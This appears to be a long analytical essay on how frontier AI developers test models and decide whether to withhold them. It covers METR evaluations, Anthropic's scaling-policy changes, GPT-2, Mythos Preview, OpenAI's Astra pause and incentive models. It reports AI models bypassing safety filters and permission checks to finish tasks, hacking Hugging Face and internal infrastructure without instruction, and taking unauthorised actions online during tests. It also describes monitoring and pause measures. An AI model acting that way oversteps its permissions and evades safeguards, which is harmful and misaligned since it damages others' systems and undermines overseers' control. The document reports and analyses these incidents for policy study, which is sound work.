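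METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June, running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not set a limit, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so from testing alone. It still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to carry out research projects of several weeks fully and reliably by itself, because the results fitted the existing trend, Anthropic had supplied a little supporting information, and the model had made poor choices on a more open-ended research task. This conclusion may well have been right, but it was based on trend and judgement, and METR said it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident.

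METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and supplemented this with its own tests. The model did much better than public models in a limited version of a popular contest to train a small language model quickly, which has a clear numerical goal. But it scored below experts on two tasks that called for open-ended reasoning. METR suspected that the model's strengths were not enough to automate AI research or speed it up drastically, because feedback in much of that research is sparse and expensive. That autumn, METR (2026) reached a similar view of Mythos 5.2. It considered the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers and thought full automation was unlikely, though it was uncertain.

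Testers can build harder tasks, but the models keep catching up. In METR's original measurements, the length of the tasks frontier models could complete doubled about every seven months, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. To stay just beyond the models for a year, a task would have to become more than three times as long at the slower pace and eight times as long at the faster one. In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models still do badly on some of them. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

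Recent Anthropic models have beaten the best human results on many of the company's automated tests of AI research, so it did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. Its February risk report assessed the danger from its models as a whole, and the report's conclusion about automated research depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it was small, its answer options were too coarse and its framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, about 6% of the sample, as a "no".

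METR nevertheless agreed that the catastrophic risk was very low. It had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field since its release. Evidence from after the release is useful, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model.

Surveys can also make a model look too capable. Anthropic's technical staff reported in April that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, and METR suspected that this was too high. More access may not settle the matter either. In its October investigation inside Anthropic, METR saw a lot of confidential evidence but found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, which extends well to either side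 of Anthropic's threshold of 2.

Anthropic has tried to build a new upper limit from its own work. In its CoBench test, a model is given the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on some past date and has to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and it counts Mythos 5.1's result as evidence that the model could not replace them. The test is a good idea because its tasks are real and the company can keep adding new ones. But Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, even though staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that Mythos 5.1 might have cut its investigations short, in which case the test did not elicit the model's full ability.

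### What self-testing adds

Any tester could make the mistakes described so far. The people who first measured GPT-4 Turbo at 5 percent worked at Meta and had no reason to make an OpenAI model look harmless. But a developer testing its own model also has a reason to prefer one result, as a company does when it sponsors a trial of its own drug. Honest staff can then make a series of reasonable choices that all favour release.

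Suppose Heron is exactly at its threshold, and its developer can defend four ways of analysing the novice study. It might count half-finished tasks, or leave out participants who missed a day. If Heron has an independent even chance of passing under each analysis, it will pass at least one 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). If the developer requires Heron to pass all four, it will do so only 6 percent of the time. Real analyses of the same data tend to agree, so the gap would be smaller, but the developer could still influence the result considerably, without falsifying anything, by choosing an analysis after seeing the data.

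Anthropic has similar freedom in choosing tasks. It may leave out slow tests, such as uplift trials, for models that do not advance the frontier, and it decides which models those are. It also decides when a test is out of date. Dropping the AI research tests was sensible because models had become too capable for them, but these were also tests on which the models did alarmingly well.

Elicitation has no natural end, so the developer has to decide when to stop. A fair rule would be to stop when several new methods in a row have failed to raise the model's score. If the developer stops as soon as a score is safely below the threshold, or reruns only the tests that went badly, it gives a borderline model extra chances to pass. Readers can't tell from a published score which rule the developer followed unless the developer also reports how many methods and runs it tried.

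A developer can also change what a score means after seeing it. Anthropic tests whether its models can run covert influence campaigns, and the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that the company associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are fair, but Anthropic knew before the test that the targets were simulated and could have decided then how much a high score would count.

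Anthropic does not always resolve such doubts in its own favour. It discounted the DNA test even though the low score was reassuring. When it found better ways to score the RNA test, it reported the new scores but kept applying its marks to the old ones so readers could compare models. The stronger safeguards on Mythos 5.1 are perhaps better evidence of caution, because they restrict access to biology that has both legitimate and dangerous uses.

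Release dates affect all of these choices. Anthropic's most important evidence about AI research comes from its staff using a model before launch, so an earlier launch leaves it with less evidence. External testers are short of time too. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It had the same time with Claude Opus 5.5, on which it ran five tasks (METR, 2026). Both external and in-house testers can say that they needed longer, as METR did with Mythos 5, but in-house testers work for the company that sets the release date. Anthropic has admitted to lapses in its testing in 2024.

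### What insiders can see

Some of the best evidence is available only to the developer, or to people it chooses to tell. Anthropic tested several versions of Mythos 5.1 during training and used the trend across them in its final decision. It could also remove the model's refusals and watch it work on real projects. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a task. A short outside test would probably have missed these cases, since they occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored.

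Outside testers have to ask developers for the kind of access that in-house testers can have throughout a model's development. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also supplied confidential information about how they used and monitored AI.

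In-house testers can also find out what went into a model's training. METR was impressed by Mythos 5.1's result in the training race but thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for such tasks. If so, the score would be weaker evidence of the model's general research ability. Anthropic's own testers could check whether this had happened, whereas METR could only raise the possibility.

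## Withholding a model

In the published frameworks, a few executives decide whether to release a model after testing. Boards and committees mostly review those decisions.

### Who can stop a release

At Anthropic, the decision belongs to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the policy, they determine whether a risk report is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. Presumably either could block a release by refusing approval, but an officer who did so would be overruling the chief executive.

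The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Williams and Freund point out that they must approve it only when the argument for going ahead relies on marginal risk, the claim that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. Anthropic designed the Trust to choose a majority of its directors, and a board can dismiss a chief executive, but doing so takes far longer than a product launch. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report, but the policy gives it no veto over an ordinary release.

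Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI announced in 2024 that this committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This gives the board a clearer power to stop a release than Anthropic's policy does, but the directors can use it only if they learn of a problem in time and are willing to overrule management.

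Anthropic's policy still requires the company to delay in some circumstances involving models that cross its AI research threshold. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It must also delay if all competitors with such models have strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker.

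In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold, so some of these conditions may already hold. The condition about competitors is much harder to meet. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to have clear evidence of a safe lead. In all other circumstances, Anthropic promises in the policy only that it "would strongly consider" a pause.

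### Forms of withholding

A developer that decides against an ordinary launch has several options, which it can combine. Most protect against misuse by the public but do much less about dangers that arise as soon as the model exists.

| Form | Risks it reduces | Risks it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Public misuse while the developer improves its safeguards | Theft, accidents in testing, use in the company's own research |
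| Staged release | Sudden, widespread harm from an ability nobody foresaw | Harm that appears only with the strongest version or takes longer to notice than the stages last |
| Access for selected users | Misuse by strangers | Leaks and misuse by approved users, and all the risks inside the company |
| Release with capabilities blocked | Misuse in the blocked fields | Users who get past the blocks, and dangers the developer didn't think to block |
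| Internal use only | Nearly all public misuse | Theft, accidents, faster AI research, misuse by staff |
| Not training the model | Every risk from that model | Risks from the company's existing models and from competitors |

Limiting access to selected users offers much less protection when the developer selects many of them. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1 percent chance per year of leaking or misusing its access. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one does so is about 5 percent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). With 5,000, it is over 99 percent. Nobody knows the real figure for a given organisation, but a developer might start with a small group because the risk rises with each organisation added.

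Developers are least willing to promise the last option in the table. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, a board member wrote that the new approach avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It withheld the others, the largest of which had 1.5 billion, because its staff had seen how fluently the model could continue a passage of text and feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI had no capability threshold at the time, so no test result triggered the decision.

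OpenAI published the second version in May, the third in August and the largest on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. In the meantime, it gave the larger versions to a few research partners and looked for signs of misuse. It found no strong evidence of any, but this was only mildly reassuring because people who pass off machine-written text as their own don't usually disclose it. The delay cost OpenAI little money because the company had no product to sell, but it annoyed outside researchers, who could not check the company's results.

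Competitors can also end a staged release early. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to train a model the same size as the largest GPT-2, and then published it. From then on, people could get a similar model to the one OpenAI was withholding. OpenAI also published the weights at each stage, so it could not have taken a version back if it had proved harmful.

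### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too powerful for public release. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* (2026) reports that in internal tests the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, some of which had survived decades of human review. This was the most prominent decision to withhold a model since GPT-2, and it was at Anthropic's discretion because the company had no threshold for cyberattacks.

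About 50 vetted cybersecurity partners received access through Project Glasswing so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable models. Simply delaying release would not have achieved this. General access to models of this class began nine weeks later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which blocked high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

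Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model but does not seem to have lost its technical lead, since Fable 5 topped every major benchmark when it came out.

Three days later, the US government invoked national security to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign-born employees. The company had to disable both models for customers worldwide. The government was concerned about a published technique that allegedly got past Fable 5's safety controls. Anthropic examined the technique and found that it produced only "minor, previously known vulnerabilities". Its staff were still negotiating with the Commerce Department on 15 June. By September, the company had released successors to both models.

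Anthropic could withdraw the models within days of releasing them because customers use Claude through the company's servers. OpenAI could not have done the same with GPT-2. The episode also showed that people other than executives can stop a release, although no company's framework mentions an order like this one.

### OpenAI's Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. It slowed the model's development and voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The threshold mattered in this case because OpenAI's rules for the Critical level also apply during development.

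Other unreleased OpenAI models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during an internal test. For two weeks, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. It paused larger training runs for longer and restarted the largest on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

Some of these requirements are expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring checks every token and uses about 20 percent more computing power. OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The monitoring is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If they cannot resolve an alert in that time, the system pauses the work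 automatically. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access. The company chose to restrict the model's strongest cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged this would also prevent some legitimate work on repairing flaws.

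OpenAI has since moved towards requiring more evidence before training continues. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats full safety cases as an aspiration and offers only initial guidelines. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, now that its models are reaching levels it mostly defined in 2023. Rewriting the rules just as a model reaches the top level invites the same suspicion as Anthropic's revised thresholds did, but OpenAI slowed Astra under the old rules first.

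### Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei disclosed two delays. They concern different models and have different reasons, though news reports sometimes treated them as one.

Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. These programs screen users' requests and the model's output. The pause has already delayed some launches and will last until the classifiers improve. Anthropic had not announced any such improvement by early December.

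The pause applies only to general release, so Anthropic can still use new models internally or offer them to selected customers. Models already on sale remain available to the public.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted more time to protect the weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as people intend. Amodei told readers that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not yet exist, so for those six weeks the delay reduces risks that the release pause does not.

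Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" for a company whose competitors are so close, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in the preceding months.

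Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after it announced the pause. One morning's trading can't show what the delays will cost, but it suggests that holding back a model will not necessarily lower a company's share price.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research aimed at improving later models. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei considers this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. He has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

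A 14-day wait would slow AI research much less than a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose Heron's developer takes 90 days to build each new model and uses each one immediately to help build the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 16 percent, to 104 days, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by at most 67 to 100 percent. The real slowdown would be smaller in either case, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. Fourteen days therefore does little to slow AI research. Its main value is probably that it gives the company time to examine a model before using it to help build the next one.

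### Risks inside the company

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, a large number for a leak, described models far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous, so the report cannot establish how widespread these views are.

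Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses models itself. This is correct, so withholding a model from release settles only part of the safety question.

A withheld model is still worth stealing, perhaps more so if thieves can't get anything like it elsewhere. They would also get it without the filters that protect the public version. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company's effort is reassuring, but the number of issues raises concern about how secure those systems were before the work began.

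Models can also do damage while their developer is testing them. OpenAI reported in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that, in the Hugging Face incident, its models compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Anthropic later found that its models had also breached real systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests.

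Good elicitation makes this problem worse, because it often means removing or reducing a model's safeguards. OpenAI had reduced them in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, and it believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. A model can therefore be more dangerous during a test than after release, at least for the harms those safeguards cover.

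Anthropic responded by pausing outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly pausing its own tests. It also stopped some of the riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported, and has since resumed most of it. Pausing the tests was sensible, but a company that pauses tests learns less about whether its models are dangerous.

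Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, welcomed the pauses at both companies but wanted something more predictable and verifiable, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

A withheld model can also speed up the company's own research, which Anthropic accounts for with its waiting period. The company may then reach the next dangerous capability sooner than it would have without the model, while the public knows only about older models. Outsiders also lose evidence from wide use, the kind of evidence METR relied on when it judged one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports.

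The rules for internal use are looser than those for release. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly higher risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly. It can keep using the model internally in the meantime. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, for the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

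Companies can also withhold a model from their own staff. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This addresses dangers inside the company much more directly than keeping the model off the market.

### Power and publicity

When a company withholds a model, only the company and those it chooses can use it. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Exclusive access to a model that good at mathematics is mostly an academic advantage, but exclusive access to one that good at hacking or weapons research would give a private company power that normally only states have.

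Project Glasswing is a good reply to this objection. A general release would have helped attackers as well as defenders, whereas repairs to widely used software protect people who never had access to the model. The restriction also ended after nine weeks. Some people told Mills they favoured companies keeping their best models permanently and selling only products built on them. The reply would be much less convincing in that case, because the companies would decide indefinitely who benefits.

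Anthropic recognises that insiders can be a threat. For models that reach its AI research threshold, it recommends that developers restrict what employees can do with them internally, "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following if other developers don't. That is hard to justify here, because Anthropic can restrict its own chief executive whatever its competitors do, even if the controls slow its research somewhat.

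Critics also suspect that withholding is a form of advertising, since calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable. People made this complaint about GPT-2 in 2019. An analysis from Fudan University interprets Anthropic's call in June for a coordinated pause as part of a longer effort, which also included defence work and cybersecurity, to position itself through safety.

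Anthropic is open about wanting some of these benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. On this view, one company's restraint spreads to the others through good publicity.

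That answer is reasonable, because a hold can protect people even if the company also enjoys the attention. But a company gets publicity only for restraint that people can see. Postponing a famous model makes headlines. Limiting its use by staff or devoting a fifth more computing power to monitoring attracts much less notice, though these measures address the risks that remain when a model stays inside the company. When Anthropic resumes general releases, it could weaken the suspicion considerably by publishing its classifiers' scores from before and after the pause, along with the score it had required.

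## Incentives to test honestly and hold back

A developer that withholds a dangerous model bears most of the loss itself, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never know they were at risk. Good publicity can make up some of the gap between the developer's loss and its own benefit, as Amodei hopes, but a simple calculation shows how large that gap can be.

### When withholding pays

Suppose a developer has promised to withhold any model that proves too dangerous, and now it has one. Withholding the model would cost the company D in lost profit. If the company releases it anyway, there is a chance p of a disaster that does harm H, and the company bears a share s of that harm. There is also a chance q that outsiders detect the broken promise, which costs the company a penalty F, including the damage to its reputation. On average, releasing the model earns D and costs psH + qF. A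 company that cares only about money therefore withholds if

D < psH + qF,

while society gains from withholding if

D < pH.

Suppose a developer has promised to withhold any model that fails its tests, and its model Heron fails. Withholding Heron would cost the developer $500 million in profit. Releasing it carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that does $100 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear 5 percent. Society's expected loss from release is $1 billion, twice the lost profit, so Heron should stay off the market. But the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million, so it will withhold Heron only if the expected penalty for breaking its promise exceeds $450 million. If outsiders have a 50 percent chance of detecting the broken promise, the penalty has to exceed $900 million. If they have a 10 percent chance, it has to exceed $4.5 billion.

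With these figures, society gains from withholding a model once the chance of disaster passes 0.5 percent, but a company that faces no penalty gains only above 10 percent.

Lawsuits can't fully close this gap, because a company can't lose more than it has. If Heron's developer is worth $5 billion, it will go bankrupt long before paying for a $100 billion disaster. Legal fines can supply part of F, but in a voluntary scheme most of it has to come from the company losing the trust of recruits, customers and governments.

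Many people at these companies also care about harm to strangers, which has the same effect as a higher s. Without any penalty, Heron's developer would withhold the model only if it counted at least half of the total harm as its own loss.

The calculation leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay. If that gain were $600 million for Heron, releasing it would be right even at a 1 percent risk, and a large penalty would keep a useful model off the market. In practice, any estimate of p could be off by a factor of several, so executives who want to launch can sincerely believe a low one.

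### The incentive not to find danger

A promise to withhold dangerous models applies only to dangers the company has found. Suppose the penalty is large enough that Heron's developer would keep its promise. If the company finds that Heron is dangerous, it withholds the model and loses $500 million in profit. If it releases Heron without finding the danger, it breaks no promise and expects to lose only $50 million, which leaves it $450 million better off.

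This gives the company a reason to test less thoroughly. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Heron is dangerous, and that a thorough test would detect the danger 90 percent of the time and a quick one 50 percent. Choosing the quick test lowers the chance of an expensive finding from 18 percent to 10 percent. This saves the company $36 million on average, in addition to the cost of better testing, but society loses $40 million on average. The penalty for releasing a model known to be dangerous created this incentive, and a harsher penalty would not correct it.

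Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down alone if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds for weapons or AI research. Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. His account supports a policy change he had spent a year pushing for, but it is also embarrassing for an employee to admit.

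A company can reduce this pressure by limiting what it stands to lose from admitting danger, or by having someone with no stake in the launch judge the tests. Anthropic mainly took the first approach when it dropped its promise to pause. But this approach also weakens a company's reason to stop.

### Competitors

Much of D is business that goes to competitors. Suppose Heron's developer has one competitor, whose model is equally capable and dangerous. If only one company releases its model, it takes $500 million of business from the other. A disaster would hurt both companies through new laws and lost customers, so each released model costs each company $50 million on average. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, with Heron's developer first.

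| | Competitor withholds | Competitor releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Heron's developer withholds** | 0, 0 | −550, +450 |
| **Heron's developer releases** | +450, −550 | −100, −100 |

Heron's developer is $450 million better off releasing whatever the competitor does, and the same is true for the competitor. So both release, and each ends up $100 million worse off than if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both companies would benefit from an enforceable agreement to withhold.

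Anthropic said it changed its policy because of "a collective action problem," which fits this table. Karnofsky disagrees that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. Suppose Heron's competitor thinks the danger is imaginary and expects to gain $100 million by catching up if both companies keep going. It would then prefer the race to any agreement, and only a law or other outside pressure could stop it.

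*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with any number of teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, is how much they mind losing to each other. At 0 they don't care who succeeds, and at 1 they consider another team's success as bad as a disaster.

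If no team knows even its own capability, each of the n teams has the same chance of winning, 1/n. A team that slightly lowers its safety level becomes a little more likely to win, but also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With more teams, each has less chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. The table applies the model's formulas with e = 1 and µ = 2.

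| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ = 10, the overall risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

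In this model, ignorance about capabilities is always safest. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities and enmity is 1, the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race, so it has less reason to make one.

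This is a problem for anyone who wants companies to publish test results, because competitors can also use the results to judge how close the race is. But the model covers a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can respond to what the others did last time. The model also considers only information about capabilities. Information about safeguards could make the race safer, because a company that can check its competitor's precautions can promise to match them. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the reasons behind them also apply to AI companies.

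### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government's 2023 initiative, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy. In a footnote to the policy's first version, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous language models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It would substantially loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and it would consult governments first.

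Anthropic broadened this exception in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. By May 2025, under version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, posing a serious risk to the world. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Anthropic still promised, in the policy's main text, to pause training if its security fell short and, as a last resort, to withdraw models or delete their weights.

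In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor develops or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's clause didn't require stronger safeguards than the competitor's, and it could apply before the competitor had crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's conditions are therefore stricter, although the requirement to keep stronger safeguards is easy to meet if the competitor has almost none.

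Both clauses rely on the argument from marginal risk. Suppose either Heron or its competitor's model would give attackers a 1 percent chance of causing the $100 billion disaster, and access to both would raise this to 1.1 percent. Once the competitor has released its model, Heron adds only $100 million in expected harm, less than the $500 million its developer would lose by withholding it. The competitor can make the same argument about its own model. Each developer is right about how much its model adds, but the two models together cause $1.1 billion in expected harm, and neither developer accepts responsibility for more than $100 million of it.

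### Anthropic drops the pledge

In version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, so it no longer needed an exception. The old exception applied only if a competitor had crossed a threshold or was about to. Anthropic can now cross a threshold first and continue, except in the limited circumstances in which it still promises to delay.

Instead of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress on them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. It promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is clearly better and Anthropic can match it at similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether the promises that depend on them apply.

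In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", unable to show that the risk was either low or high. Second, Washington had turned against regulation. Third, the company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. On this last point it cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

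Biology is the clearest case of ambiguous evidence. Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argues that if the company paused in such a situation, most people would think it was raising a false alarm, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

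The company's leaders also thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the security requirements by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. D in the inequality had grown from the cost of a few months' delay to perhaps most of the company's future business, which even a large loss of reputation was unlikely to outweigh.

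Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In 2023, a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that the company would never change them.

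In his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the pledge in practice. He still thinks people relied on the promise and that breaking it makes later agreements harder to trust. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable for having made the promise.

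Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, at first reacted badly to Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause, but then became more positive. They had already thought the company unlikely to pause, and they worried that keeping the pledge and using the exception would encourage it to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer an honest policy to a strict one that the company won't follow, but they also think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They suggest promises it could realistically have made alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain capability level.

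Karnofsky and his critics agree on more than their dispute suggests. Hardly any of them think Anthropic should have paused merely because it had once promised to. But the critics are right that the company benefited from a promise that sounded firmer than it was, since Anthropic had presented it to a government as a main feature of its policy.

Breaking the promise doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's business much. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that by September the company was preparing to sell shares and had made a profit for two consecutive quarters. Anthropic might have done even better if it had kept the promise, but other companies will have noticed that the visible penalty was small.

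### The race to the top

Anthropic has always argued that competition can also make companies safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". The strongest form of the argument holds even if competitors aren't conscientious. One company shows that a safeguard works and publishes the method, which makes it easier to copy. Recruits and customers then ask other companies why they don't have it. Once several companies have it, legislators can require it with little resistance. Amodei thinks this works best when the safest company is also the leader, though he admits that leading speeds up the whole field.

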